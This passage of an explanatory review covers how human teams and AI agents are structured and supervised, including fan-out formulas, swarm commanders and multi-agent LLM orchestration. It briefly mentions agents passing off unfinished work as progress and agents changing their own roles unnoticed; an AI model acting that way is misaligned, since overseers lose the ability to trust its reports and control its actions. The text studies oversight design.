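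In *Inducing Adaptation in Organizations*, Entin, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied whether teams would act on such signs. Thirty officers formed five teams of six, three with a divisional structure and two with a functional one. All five teams trained with elements of both structures and then played two missions that suited their own structure. Between the missions, they had 45 minutes to plan who would control new weapons against ballistic missiles, which gave them practice in reassigning equipment.

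The third mission suited the opposite structure. Before it, the researchers told each team that the enemy was changing its defences and showed it how badly other teams had done with the same mismatch. The team then had another 45 minutes to reassign its equipment and roles. Entin and colleagues measured how much of the equipment was assigned as it would be in the ideal structure for the new mission.

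No team made a full switch:

- Two divisional teams moved to a mixture of the two structures, but at most 38% of their equipment matched the ideal functional arrangement.
- The third divisional team kept 81% of its equipment in the old arrangement.
- Both functional teams changed little or nothing. After playing the mission and doing so with the wrong structure, one of them planned substantial changes, but the experiment ended before it could try them.

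Most teams recognised the mismatch, at least after the researchers pointed it out, but resisted changing. Officers said they were only just learning their roles and worried about using unfamiliar equipment with little practice. They also struggled to picture how a different structure would work. Some didn't realise how badly they were doing, because they judged success by whether they captured the final objective and overlooked their losses. When teams did change to even out the workload, they sometimes split up equipment that members normally used together, so they had to coordinate more.

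The paper does not report whether the teams that changed more did better, so it cannot show that the others were wrong to hold back. Hocevar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in the programme that gives some reason for caution. All nine teams chose a familiar structure over two that a computer model had rated more highly, and the familiar structure then outperformed one of the model's designs. The comparison was not quite fair, because that design had four commanders instead of six and the training had not prepared the teams well for it. Still, a model can easily recommend the wrong change if it ignores what people have practised.

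The flood commander can roughly estimate whether reorganising is worthwhile. Suppose 20 tasks remain for the night. Under the present structure, 15 of them need both chiefs, but with one chief for each bank only 3 would. If each joint task takes five minutes to coordinate, reorganising saves 12 × 5 = 60 minutes. If handing over and learning the new roles takes 40 minutes in total, the change is worth making. If reorganising removed fewer than eight joint tasks, the team would do better to keep its present structure. Spending those 40 minutes may also be much less disruptive at 5:00 than at 8:30.

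Entin and colleagues recommend giving teams a library of ready-made structures and models for testing a change before making it. SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams* describes the US research organisation's recent attempt to build something similar. SRI presented parts of the work at a command-and-control conference in 2025. A large language model proposes how to divide a mission among people and machines, and simulations are used to improve the design. A doctrine that every person and agent knows limits what the model can propose. SRI's researchers say that systems based on language models alone tend to produce teams whose members cannot easily observe or direct one another. They have run a user study with SRI staff, but the account gives no results. Such a tool could compare the two structures for the flood team in minutes, but the comparison would mislead the commander if it left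 out the time people need to learn new roles.

### Calling a named play

Teams can change more easily if they agree on some changes in advance. A sports team practises named plays so that the captain can tell everyone what to do with one word. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people delegate to machines in the same way. The commander calls a known play and sets limits, and the agents work out the rest.

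This requires a shared hierarchical task model, which breaks each task into smaller tasks in a way that both the commander and the agents know. The commander can then delegate the whole task or specify some parts of it in detail. If the dam warning makes the sports hall unsafe, for example, the flood team might use a play called "Move shelter":

1. The commander calls "Move shelter", from the sports hall to a college on higher ground, to finish by 8:30.
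2. The commander sets two limits. No vehicle may use the river road, and anyone who needs medical care goes first.
3. The boat agent plans how to carry the people, the stock agent works out what the college will need, and the truck agent plans the deliveries.
4. The chiefs check the combined plan and change any part they disagree with.
5. The agents carry out the plan and report at once if they cannot keep to a limit or the deadline.

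The name saves words, and each member also learns from it what the others are about to do. When the supplies chief hears "Move shelter", the chief knows that the boats will be busy and that water must reach the college before the evacuees do.

Miller and Parasuraman also redefine the level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks. For a chief, "mostly autonomous" is a less useful description of the truck agent than a list of its permissions: it may choose routes freely, needs approval to change a destination, and may never send a truck through moving water. Miller and Parasuraman prefer that a person adjust the automation rather than have it adjust itself. A chief who calls the play knows that the agents' roles have changed, but might not notice if the agents changed their own roles.

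Tests of play-calling are encouraging. In three experiments reported in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could use plays, steer the robots from point to point, or do both. The flexible interface improved overall performance.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with six pairs of people. Each pair shared a pool of simulated drones and searched two neighbouring areas. In order of priority, they had to deal with high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer text messages. In one condition, they controlled the drones manually. In another, tools helped them manage the cameras, for example by showing which drones had a clear line of sight. In the third, they could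 call plays, such as monitoring a road, and the drones handled both the flying and the cameras. The pairs were most accurate and scored highest overall when they could call plays.

The study tested only six pairs, all of them young men who regularly played video games, so the result may not apply to experienced commanders. Fern and colleagues also expected the value of plays to depend on how well they suited the task, and they had chosen both the plays and the task. A real emergency may not match any play. If the road to the college has collapsed, "Move shelter" could start a well-rehearsed operation that the team cannot finish. The agents therefore need to check that a play's conditions hold before starting it, and the commander needs to be able to fall back on a plain statement of intent.

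### Relief from work and readiness to take over

Letting agents do more without being asked frees the commander's time but makes it harder to follow what they are doing. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) measured this loss of awareness in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, using a team of one robot and two people. The team fetched and built kits of Lego parts. The robot could only fetch, while the two people, a participant and a researcher acting as assistant, could do both.

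Twenty students each took part in one of three conditions. In the first, the participant assigned all the tasks; in the second, the participant chose only his or her own tasks and the robot assigned the rest; in the third, the robot assigned everything. Participants had three minutes to study the schedule before work began. After about 200 seconds, the researchers stopped the work for an unannounced SAGAT test on what each team member had done, was doing and would do next.

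The score counted mistakes, so a lower score was better. Naming a task that someone was not doing counted as one mistake, as did leaving out a task they were doing. Mistaking one task for another therefore counted as two.

| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current actions | Mistakes about all past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
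| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

When the robot assigned everything, participants made significantly more mistakes about current actions than when they shared the decisions with it, and significantly more mistakes about past actions than when they decided alone. The other differences in the table were not significant. On average, participants under full robot control were wrong about roughly one teammate's current task.

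Participants who assigned all the tasks were also more confident that they knew what the team was doing than those who shared the decision, but they were no more accurate. A commander's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they could take over.

Making the decisions may not fully explain the difference, because people who assigned tasks worked with them before the three-minute review began and so probably spent longer thinking about the schedule. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people under full robot control the same total time. The groups were also small, with about seven people each. Participants were also asked who would do the remaining work if the robot dropped out. This question came closest to measuring readiness to take over, but the paper doesn't report the results.

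The result agrees with older research on automation. Gombolay and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber in which more automation improved performance while it worked, but left people performing much worse when it failed. Automation may not reduce people's workload either. In a 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley, the level of automation changed during the task, and people found periods of high automation no less demanding, because they were also monitoring the machine.

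People may still prefer the arrangement that leaves them less aware. In earlier work by Gombolay and colleagues, participants liked leaving scheduling to the robot, and teams were more efficient when they did. The researchers therefore recommend that a person keep the main authority when that person is likely to have to step in or when a poor response would have serious consequences. In other cases, the robot can decide.

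The dam warning can change whether the supplies chief should let the truck agent reassign trucks freely. Suppose free reassignment saves the chief ten minutes an hour, but if the chief suddenly has to take over, working out what the agent has done will delay the trucks by 40 minutes. If a minute of the chief's time matters as much as a minute of delay, free reassignment is worthwhile as long as the chance of a takeover in that hour is below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If that chance rises from 5% on a quiet afternoon to 50% after the dam warning, the expected delay rises from two minutes to 20, and free reassignment is no longer worthwhile.

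But the warning also makes the chief busier, so each minute saved is worth more. If a minute saved is worth twice as much as a minute of delay, the break-even point rises to 50%. The chief may therefore most need to hand over work when losing track of it is most dangerous.

Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe the same trade-off for people who direct swarms of robots. They discuss balancing the two effects through flexible autonomy, which changes the level of autonomy during the work. The supplies chief could let the truck agent choose routes throughout the evening, but personally decide which trucks go to which bank. That keeps the chief involved in the decisions that would matter most in a takeover.

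A fixed level of control can also suit one person and not another. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), two operators worked with a group of robots. When the researchers restricted each operator to one job and one way of giving commands, the operator in charge of transport reported a much lower workload and less engagement. The other operator's workload and awareness stayed about the same. When both could choose their jobs and methods, the operator who had been limited to transport reported a higher workload but also more engagement. These were the operators' own ratings, so they do not show who could have taken over successfully.

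When a takeover becomes necessary, the truck agent should keep control until the supplies chief is ready, unless the agent's current actions are dangerous. The agent can first list what each truck is doing, what the agent has changed in the past half hour, and which commitments the chief can no longer reverse. The chief then repeats back the most urgent commitment and takes control at an agreed moment, so that exactly one of them is always directing the trucks.

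## How many agents can one commander follow?

Splitting the flood team by river bank would give each chief four agents to direct instead of two. Whether a chief can manage four depends on how long each agent works well alone and how long the chief must then spend on it. Robotics researchers combine these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct at once.

### Calculating fan-out

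Neglect time is how long an agent can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. Fan-out is then

neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose the truck agent works well for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the chief's attention. While it works alone, the chief has time to help six other agents for 20 seconds each. The fan-out is therefore 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

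The chief also has to recall what each agent was doing. If regaining awareness adds 10 seconds to each intervention, the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. A status summary that saved those 10 seconds would raise the fan-out as much as enabling each agent to work alone for another minute.

Both results assume that the chief never pauses. Seven agents at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, the chief could direct only four agents in the first case and three in the second.

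Measured fan-out varies widely with the task. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that could not. By the formula, each robot took up about 43% of a person's time if it could plan and 60% if it could not, so one person could manage two of the first kind but only one of the second. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person controlled from one to 12 drones.

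### When agents need help at once or depend on one another

The formula treats the agents as identical and independent, and it leaves out the chance that several will need help at the same moment, as they often will in an emergency. If the bridge closes and all seven agents need 20 seconds of help, the last one waits two minutes and the average wait is one minute, even if the chief works without a break.

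*Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment that measured this kind of waiting. Remote operators had to help automated vehicles that stopped at road works to continue. The average wait per request grew as operators received more requests. At every level of demand, vehicles waited least when operators gave instructions by a method called path planning and most when they used one called trajectory guidance. A better way of giving instructions can therefore shorten waits without any change to the vehicles' autonomy.

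Fan-out falls further when agents depend on each other. Suppose the chief must spend another 20 seconds checking the boat agent's plan before redirecting the truck agent. Interaction time doubles to 40 seconds and fan-out falls to 4. If each change also disrupts other agents' work, so that they need help after 60 seconds instead of 120, fan-out falls to 2.5. The chief may therefore find it easier to direct seven robots searching separate streets than three specialists who share a shelter plan.

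### Waiting that the commander doesn't notice

An agent may also wait because nobody realises that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this delay, and the time spent queueing, to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In the example with 120 and 20 seconds, suppose an agent typically waits 40 seconds before the chief notices a problem. The fan-out is then 120 ÷ (20 + 40) + 1 = 3. Halving the wait would raise it to 4, but halving the intervention time would raise it only to 3.4, so an alert that shows the chief which agent needs help can be more useful than a faster way to give that agent orders.

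Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. The researchers used mouse clicks and time stamps to separate three kinds of waiting:

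| Why a drone waited | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |

Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easy session and 72% in the hard one. In typical cases, a drone circled over a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a danger zone while the operator did nothing.

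Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the hard session by 36% to 67%, depending on the automated help operators had. The smallest drop came when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. One of the more helpful-looking versions, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them, did badly. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked the drones.

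Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The measure of lost awareness is also indirect. It counts any time when a drone needed help and the operator was not active, so an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking before touching the mouse would count as unaware. But unnoticed waits were more than seven times as long as queues, so some misclassification would not change the main result. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person can control.

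### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Field exercises seem to contradict these small numbers. In the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns to gather intelligence and secure a target. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one team's two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

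The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model, and chose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, instead of steering vehicles. A program called the dispatcher picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team had also prepared mission plans that could start many tactics at once. On the exercise's busiest day, the opening plan contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles, so the commander was following something closer to eight groups than 80 separate machines.

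Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, they counted 60 or more as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%, reached that level, but the share varied a great deal:

| Shift | Vehicles | Share of estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 74 real vehicles deployed | 16.2% |
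| 16 November, remainder | 103 deployed, real and simulated | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday | More than 100 simulated vehicles active at the peak | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders | 110 deployed, real and simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

The number of vehicles does not explain the differences. On 16 November, visitors were watching and the team wanted every vehicle in the air at once. Vehicles blocked one another, and the commander began giving extra orders to free them instead of letting them clear the blockages themselves. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to regain awareness of how many vehicles were still active, how many had been disabled by simulated enemies, and which drones needed new batteries.

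The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day with only 30 simulated vehicles. The communications network kept failing, and the system did not respond properly to the commander's orders. One of the commanders later described feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. In some shifts it could have picked real drones instead of the simulated ones the commander wanted, which might have endangered the safety crew standing nearby. The commander had to select each vehicle by hand and lost the advantage of working with groups.

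On 18 November, the two commanders each took one side of the area. The commander whom Adams and colleagues measured was never overloaded, even though the team deployed more real vehicles than before. Dividing the area probably helped, but network failures also left that commander with little to do for part of the shift.

The exercise shows that one person can launch and redirect a very large swarm, but it is weaker evidence that one person can follow it. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher and relayed messages. In the one-commander shifts described here, the totals above 100 included simulated vehicles, which cannot get in each other's way. The workload figures are also rough. The commander's job depended heavily on vision, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker,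 so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Stress probably inflated the estimates of physical workload. Even with a comfortable workload, a commander may have a poor understanding of what the vehicles are doing.

*From One to Many* (2024) found that people who directed larger active swarms had a higher cognitive load, and that longer sessions made the task seem harder. It suggests reducing the number of robots over time to balance the demand. For example, a flood commander could give a tired chief fewer agents at midnight than at noon.

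### Putting an intermediate layer in between

The OFFSET dispatcher was one kind of intermediate layer, because it turned one order into instructions for many vehicles. Armies have long had a human one, the commander's staff. Madison and colleagues write that military operations have become too complex for one person to understand quickly and accurately, so commanders depend heavily on their staff to process and analyse information and recommend what to do. In the flood team, the two chiefs do this work.

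The US Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software agent that acted as an intermediary between one operator and several robots. The operator dealt with RoboLeader, which planned the robots' routes and sent them detailed commands.

In the first experiment, reported in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people searched a simulated town for armed insurgents and bombs. Everyone worked once with four robots and once with eight, and half had help from an agent called RoboLeader. When a road was blocked or new intelligence arrived, the agent proposed a new route, which the operator could accept or change. Its users finished their missions about 13% faster, in 20.7 minutes instead of 23.8. It made no significant difference to the number of targets they found, their workload or their awareness.

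Doubling the number of robots from four to eight had a larger effect. People found fewer targets, reported a higher workload, and scored only about half as well on questions about the situation. RoboLeader did not prevent this, which may be because it reduced the number of orders the operator had to give but did not condense the information coming back. It took over route planning, but the robots could not recognise targets, so the operator still had to watch every camera.

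People with RoboLeader also enlarged the robots' video feeds less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as complacency. They did not find fewer targets, however, so checking the feeds less may have been harmless or even efficient. It would matter more in a task where the feeds showed mistakes in RoboLeader's routes.

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) tested the next version of the software by asking 28 people to surround a moving truck with four ground robots, which is hard to do by hand. The software repeatedly worked out the truck's escape routes and sent the nearest robots to block them. Participants surrounded the truck 63% of the time by hand and 89% of the time with the software, and they reported a lower workload with it. Software suits this task because coordinating four robots against a moving target is mostly calculation.

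*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined how much of the work to hand over to an agent called RoboLeader. Thirty people each led a convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while watching for armed people nearby. RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart when giving partial help, and also proposed new routes when giving full help.

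| Measure | No help | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 55% | 65% | 64% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Both levels of help significantly improved the detection of threats and reduced workload. Awareness did not change significantly overall, but the effect differed between people. Without help, those who did worse on a test of spatial orientation answered 57% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 84% for the others. With RoboLeader, they did almost as well as the others. People who did well on the test found the most threats with partial help and lost some of that gain with full help. A commander could therefore let a chief who struggles with maps hand over more of the routing than a chief who reads them easily.

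In these experiments, the intermediate layer saved time and effort without a measurable loss of awareness. But there was only one layer, and the operator could still see each robot's camera, so the results may not apply to a commander who receives only summaries.

### The cost of depth

Suppose a commander has 125 agents and nobody can follow more than five subordinates. Twenty-five leaders each direct five agents, five senior leaders each direct five of those leaders, and the commander directs the five senior leaders. This structure keeps everyone within the limit, but it needs 30 intermediate leaders, and news from an agent takes three handovers to reach the commander.

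Even if each of three handovers passes on 90% of what matters, the commander receives only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When a decision depends on two facts from different branches, as in a hidden profile, the chance that both arrive is about 53%.

Wider spans reduce the number of handovers:

| Span | Intermediate leaders | Handovers | Share that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 73% |
| 11 or 12 | 11 | 2 | 81% |
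| 125 | 0 | 1 | 90%, if one person could follow them all |

The 81% figure holds only if leaders with 12 subordinates report as well as leaders with five. If the extra load meant they passed on only 85% of the information, 72% would reach the commander and the flatter structure would lose its advantage. The best span therefore depends on how quickly reporting gets worse as leaders become busier.

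Adding levels to the hierarchy also slows reporting. If three levels each report every ten minutes, a fact that just misses each report takes nearly half an hour to reach the commander. Madison and colleagues give the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War in 1982, where communication problems and confusion kept British forces from assessing their progress accurately. The British won, but with serious losses, including their battalion commander.

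The 90% figure assumes that losses are random, which is optimistic. Leaders at every level may drop the same kind of fact, such as the crack in the embankment, so the commander can hear nothing about a subject even when the average is good.

Sending the same fact up a second, independent chain with the same losses raises the chance that it arrives from 73% to about 93%. Sending everything twice would overload the commander, so the second route should carry only a short list of urgent facts, such as danger to life or a threat to the purpose of the operation. The flood commander could let any agent report these facts directly and inform its chief at the same time.

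The intermediate layer can also practise on its own. Madison and colleagues describe US Army exercises in which a staff practises exchanging information, making recommendations and issuing orders without deploying the whole unit. A commander could do the same with AI leaders by giving them simulated reports that contain ten important facts and counting how many of those facts reach the commander.

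### Supervising many software agents

Robots mostly need someone to direct their movements, but many software agents produce work that someone has to read, so interaction time has to include checking that work. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and a person needs ten minutes to check the result properly. The fan-out is 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4. If the person skims each result in one minute, the formula gives 31. Interaction time is supposed to be long enough to restore the work to an acceptable standard, but someone who skims cannot tell whether the work is acceptable. The agents stay busy either way, but the person can handle the additional 27 only by not checking results properly.

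Faster agents can reduce the number one person can direct. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes and checking still takes ten, fan-out falls from 4 to 2. The person can direct more agents only if checking also gets faster or less of the work needs checking.

The numbers people report in 2026 are therefore hard to interpret. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home, and US Army Cyber Command had 17 "agentic mission elements" by August, but these counts don't show how closely anyone checked the agents' work. People can miss some of that work, as in the Microsoft study, where machine-learning researchers' agents produced more than any one researcher understood.

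A commander can check a random sample thoroughly instead of skimming everything. If 10% of the results contain a serious fault, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one result in 125 is faulty, the chance falls to 16%. Sampling can therefore reveal an agent's common weaknesses but will probably miss a rare disaster, so a person should still check every action that would be hard to undo.

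The commander can find a particular chief's limit by planting known errors in simulated work and varying the number of agents. If the chief catches nine out of ten errors with four agents but only five with twelve, twelve is too many, even if no agent has to wait.

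## Can an AI agent do the commander's work?

A chief who can follow four agents but not twelve could put another AI agent in charge of the twelve. RoboLeader did a small part of this job when it planned routes for robots. Agents built on language models can do more of it, in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example from the flood | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| An AI leads other AIs under a human | A lead agent directs the stock agent and the truck agent, and reports to the supplies chief | The supplies chief |
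| An AI serves on a human commander's staff | An agent reads both sections' reports and offers the commander three options | The commander |
| An AI directs people | An agent tells volunteers which trucks to load | The agent, unless someone overrules it |

Researchers have run thousands of trials with software-only teams but know much less about AIs that direct people. Hughes and Habli found AIs managing others in only two of 54 experiments on human-AI teams.

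### How a lead agent divides and merges work

A lead agent divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025 by the developer of the Claude models, describes one that researches questions on the web:

1. The lead agent analyses the question and plans the research.
2. It saves the plan outside its working memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
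3. It creates sub-agents and briefs each one on its objective, the format of its answer, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of its task.
4. The sub-agents search at the same time, and each returns a condensed report.
5. The lead agent merges the reports and sends out more sub-agents if something is missing.
6. A separate agent matches the claims in the final answer to their sources.

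The brief matters because each sub-agent has its own working memory. At first, lead agents gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early lead agents also misjudged how much help they needed, and some created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agents' instructions, such as using one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison.

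On Anthropic's own research test, a lead agent with sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. Good leadership may explain only part of the gain. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent allowed the same number of tokens might have scored closer to the multi-agent system.

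The lead agent also had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish. It couldn't redirect them in the meantime, and they couldn't coordinate with one another. If the bridge closed a minute after the truck agent began planning, such a lead agent couldn't tell the truck agent until the plan was complete.

### The lead agent's written record

Because a lead agent's memory is limited, developers have it write down what it knows. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a Microsoft system whose lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator starts with a task ledger. For the flood, it might look like this:

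| Part of the ledger | Example |
|---|---|
| Verified facts | The bridge closed at 3:00 |
| Facts to look up | How deep is the water on the south road? |
| Facts to work out | How much water do 80 people need for 24 hours? |
| Educated guesses | The sports hall probably has a loading door |
| Plan | The stock agent calculates the load, then the truck agent plans the route |

After each step, the Orchestrator fills in a second record, the progress ledger, by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. Each time the team repeats itself or makes no progress, a counter rises. When the counter passes two, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan.

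The other agents must then clear their memories and start again from the new plan. This removes outdated information, such as a truck agent's belief that the school is still the shelter. But it also erases anything an agent noticed and didn't report, so the lead agent should ask for unreported facts before it resets the team.

A human can also intervene through a written record. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later Microsoft system, the lead agent agrees on a plan with the user and needs the user's approval to change it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes agents for mathematical research that use a ledger listing each task with its owner and status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner, and the ledger's fixed fields make it harder for an agent to use vague language to pass off unfinished work as progress.

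Agents can also keep such a record without a leader. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), they maintained a shared graph of their tasks. These teams sent fewer messages, overwrote each other's files less often and were more accurate than teams with other common structures.

### When a leader helps and when it slows the team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team structures. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and every structure had the same tools and computing budget. The table shows how much better or worse teams did than a single agent.

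| Task | Single agent's score | Team with a leader | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. Leaders still assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly. The resulting messages used tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

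Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks alone, and this finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones will pass that mark on more tasks, so a commander should first check whether one agent can do the whole job.

The limit that a task's structure places on a team doesn't depend on the model. Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, the greatest possible speedup is

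1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*).

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only about 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving teams of up to five agents 20 programming tasks. Some teams had their tasks assigned in advance, while others chose their own.

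| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the prerequisites were ready, but a fast agent could pick up work a slow one hadn't reached. In the other teams, the researchers assigned the tasks. No agent led either kind of team, so the experiment shows the value of clear ownership more than the value of a leader who responds to events.

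A leader can also stop errors from spreading. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a leader. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures create during a task, not how often teams failed. Failure rates differed much less. On average, teams whose agents worked separately failed 63% of tasks, teams with a leader 54%, and single agents 53%.

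The clearest benefit for shared awareness is that agents less often fail to use facts that someone has already established. The rate of this error was 24.1% when agents worked separately, 11.2% in teams of peers and 8.3% under a leader. But the rate of coordination failures was 12.4% in teams that combined a leader with direct contact between agents, compared with 1.8% under a leader alone. This is another reason to let the boat agent and the truck agent exchange facts but leave changes of plan to the chiefs.

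Leaders can do harm when they send work back. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write a business report on each of 43 laptops, once with a manager agent that could order up to two revisions and once with a manager agent that could only comment. The power to order revisions raised token use by 51.5%, and five AI judges rated those reports slightly less useful (4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72).

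The first drafts in the two versions were indistinguishable. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". The judges marked this down as padding. Some of these words might help a flood commander, who needs to know when an arrival time is uncertain, and the word counts don't distinguish honest doubt from evasion. Two human raters preferred the reports without forced revisions in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when it fails a definite check. For example, a lead agent could reject a route because it crosses a flooded road, but not because it seems weak.

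### How agent teams lose what one member knows

Agents face the same difficulty as people in a hidden profile. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists limited perspective as one cause of failure. Each agent sees only part of the situation, so it decides on incomplete information. Even when one agent has the right answer and shares it, the others may not adopt it.

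Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates in which teams of agents reached a wrong answer. They compared them with 500 debates that ended correctly:

| Problem | Debates that succeeded | Debates that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| The team agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| The team kept a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

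Successful teams made as many reasoning errors as unsuccessful ones, but they corrected them. This difference is partly true by definition, since a team that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something. A more informative finding is that problems of agreement increased in the second round, just after the agents first saw one another's answers. This supports the advice to collect both chiefs' recommendations before they discuss them.

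Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, and they suppressed correct minority answers more often. A hierarchy stopped teams from switching back and forth between answers but did not significantly reduce failures. Access to documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate on questions that combine several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small, so today's best models may fail less often.

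An earlier study by Pan and colleagues had similar results. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they found 14 kinds of failure across five systems, including memory lapses and faulty checking, and clearer roles and better leadership did not fix them.

Shared memory and human approval may work better together. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions and found that adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing structured their work. Performance improved when the team had a shared memory and certain actions needed a designated member's approval. But the people in these teams were simulated, and real people may approve things they haven't read.

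### AI agents on a commander's staff

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. That month, Tucker (2026) noted in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* that concerns remained about the power and governance of such software.

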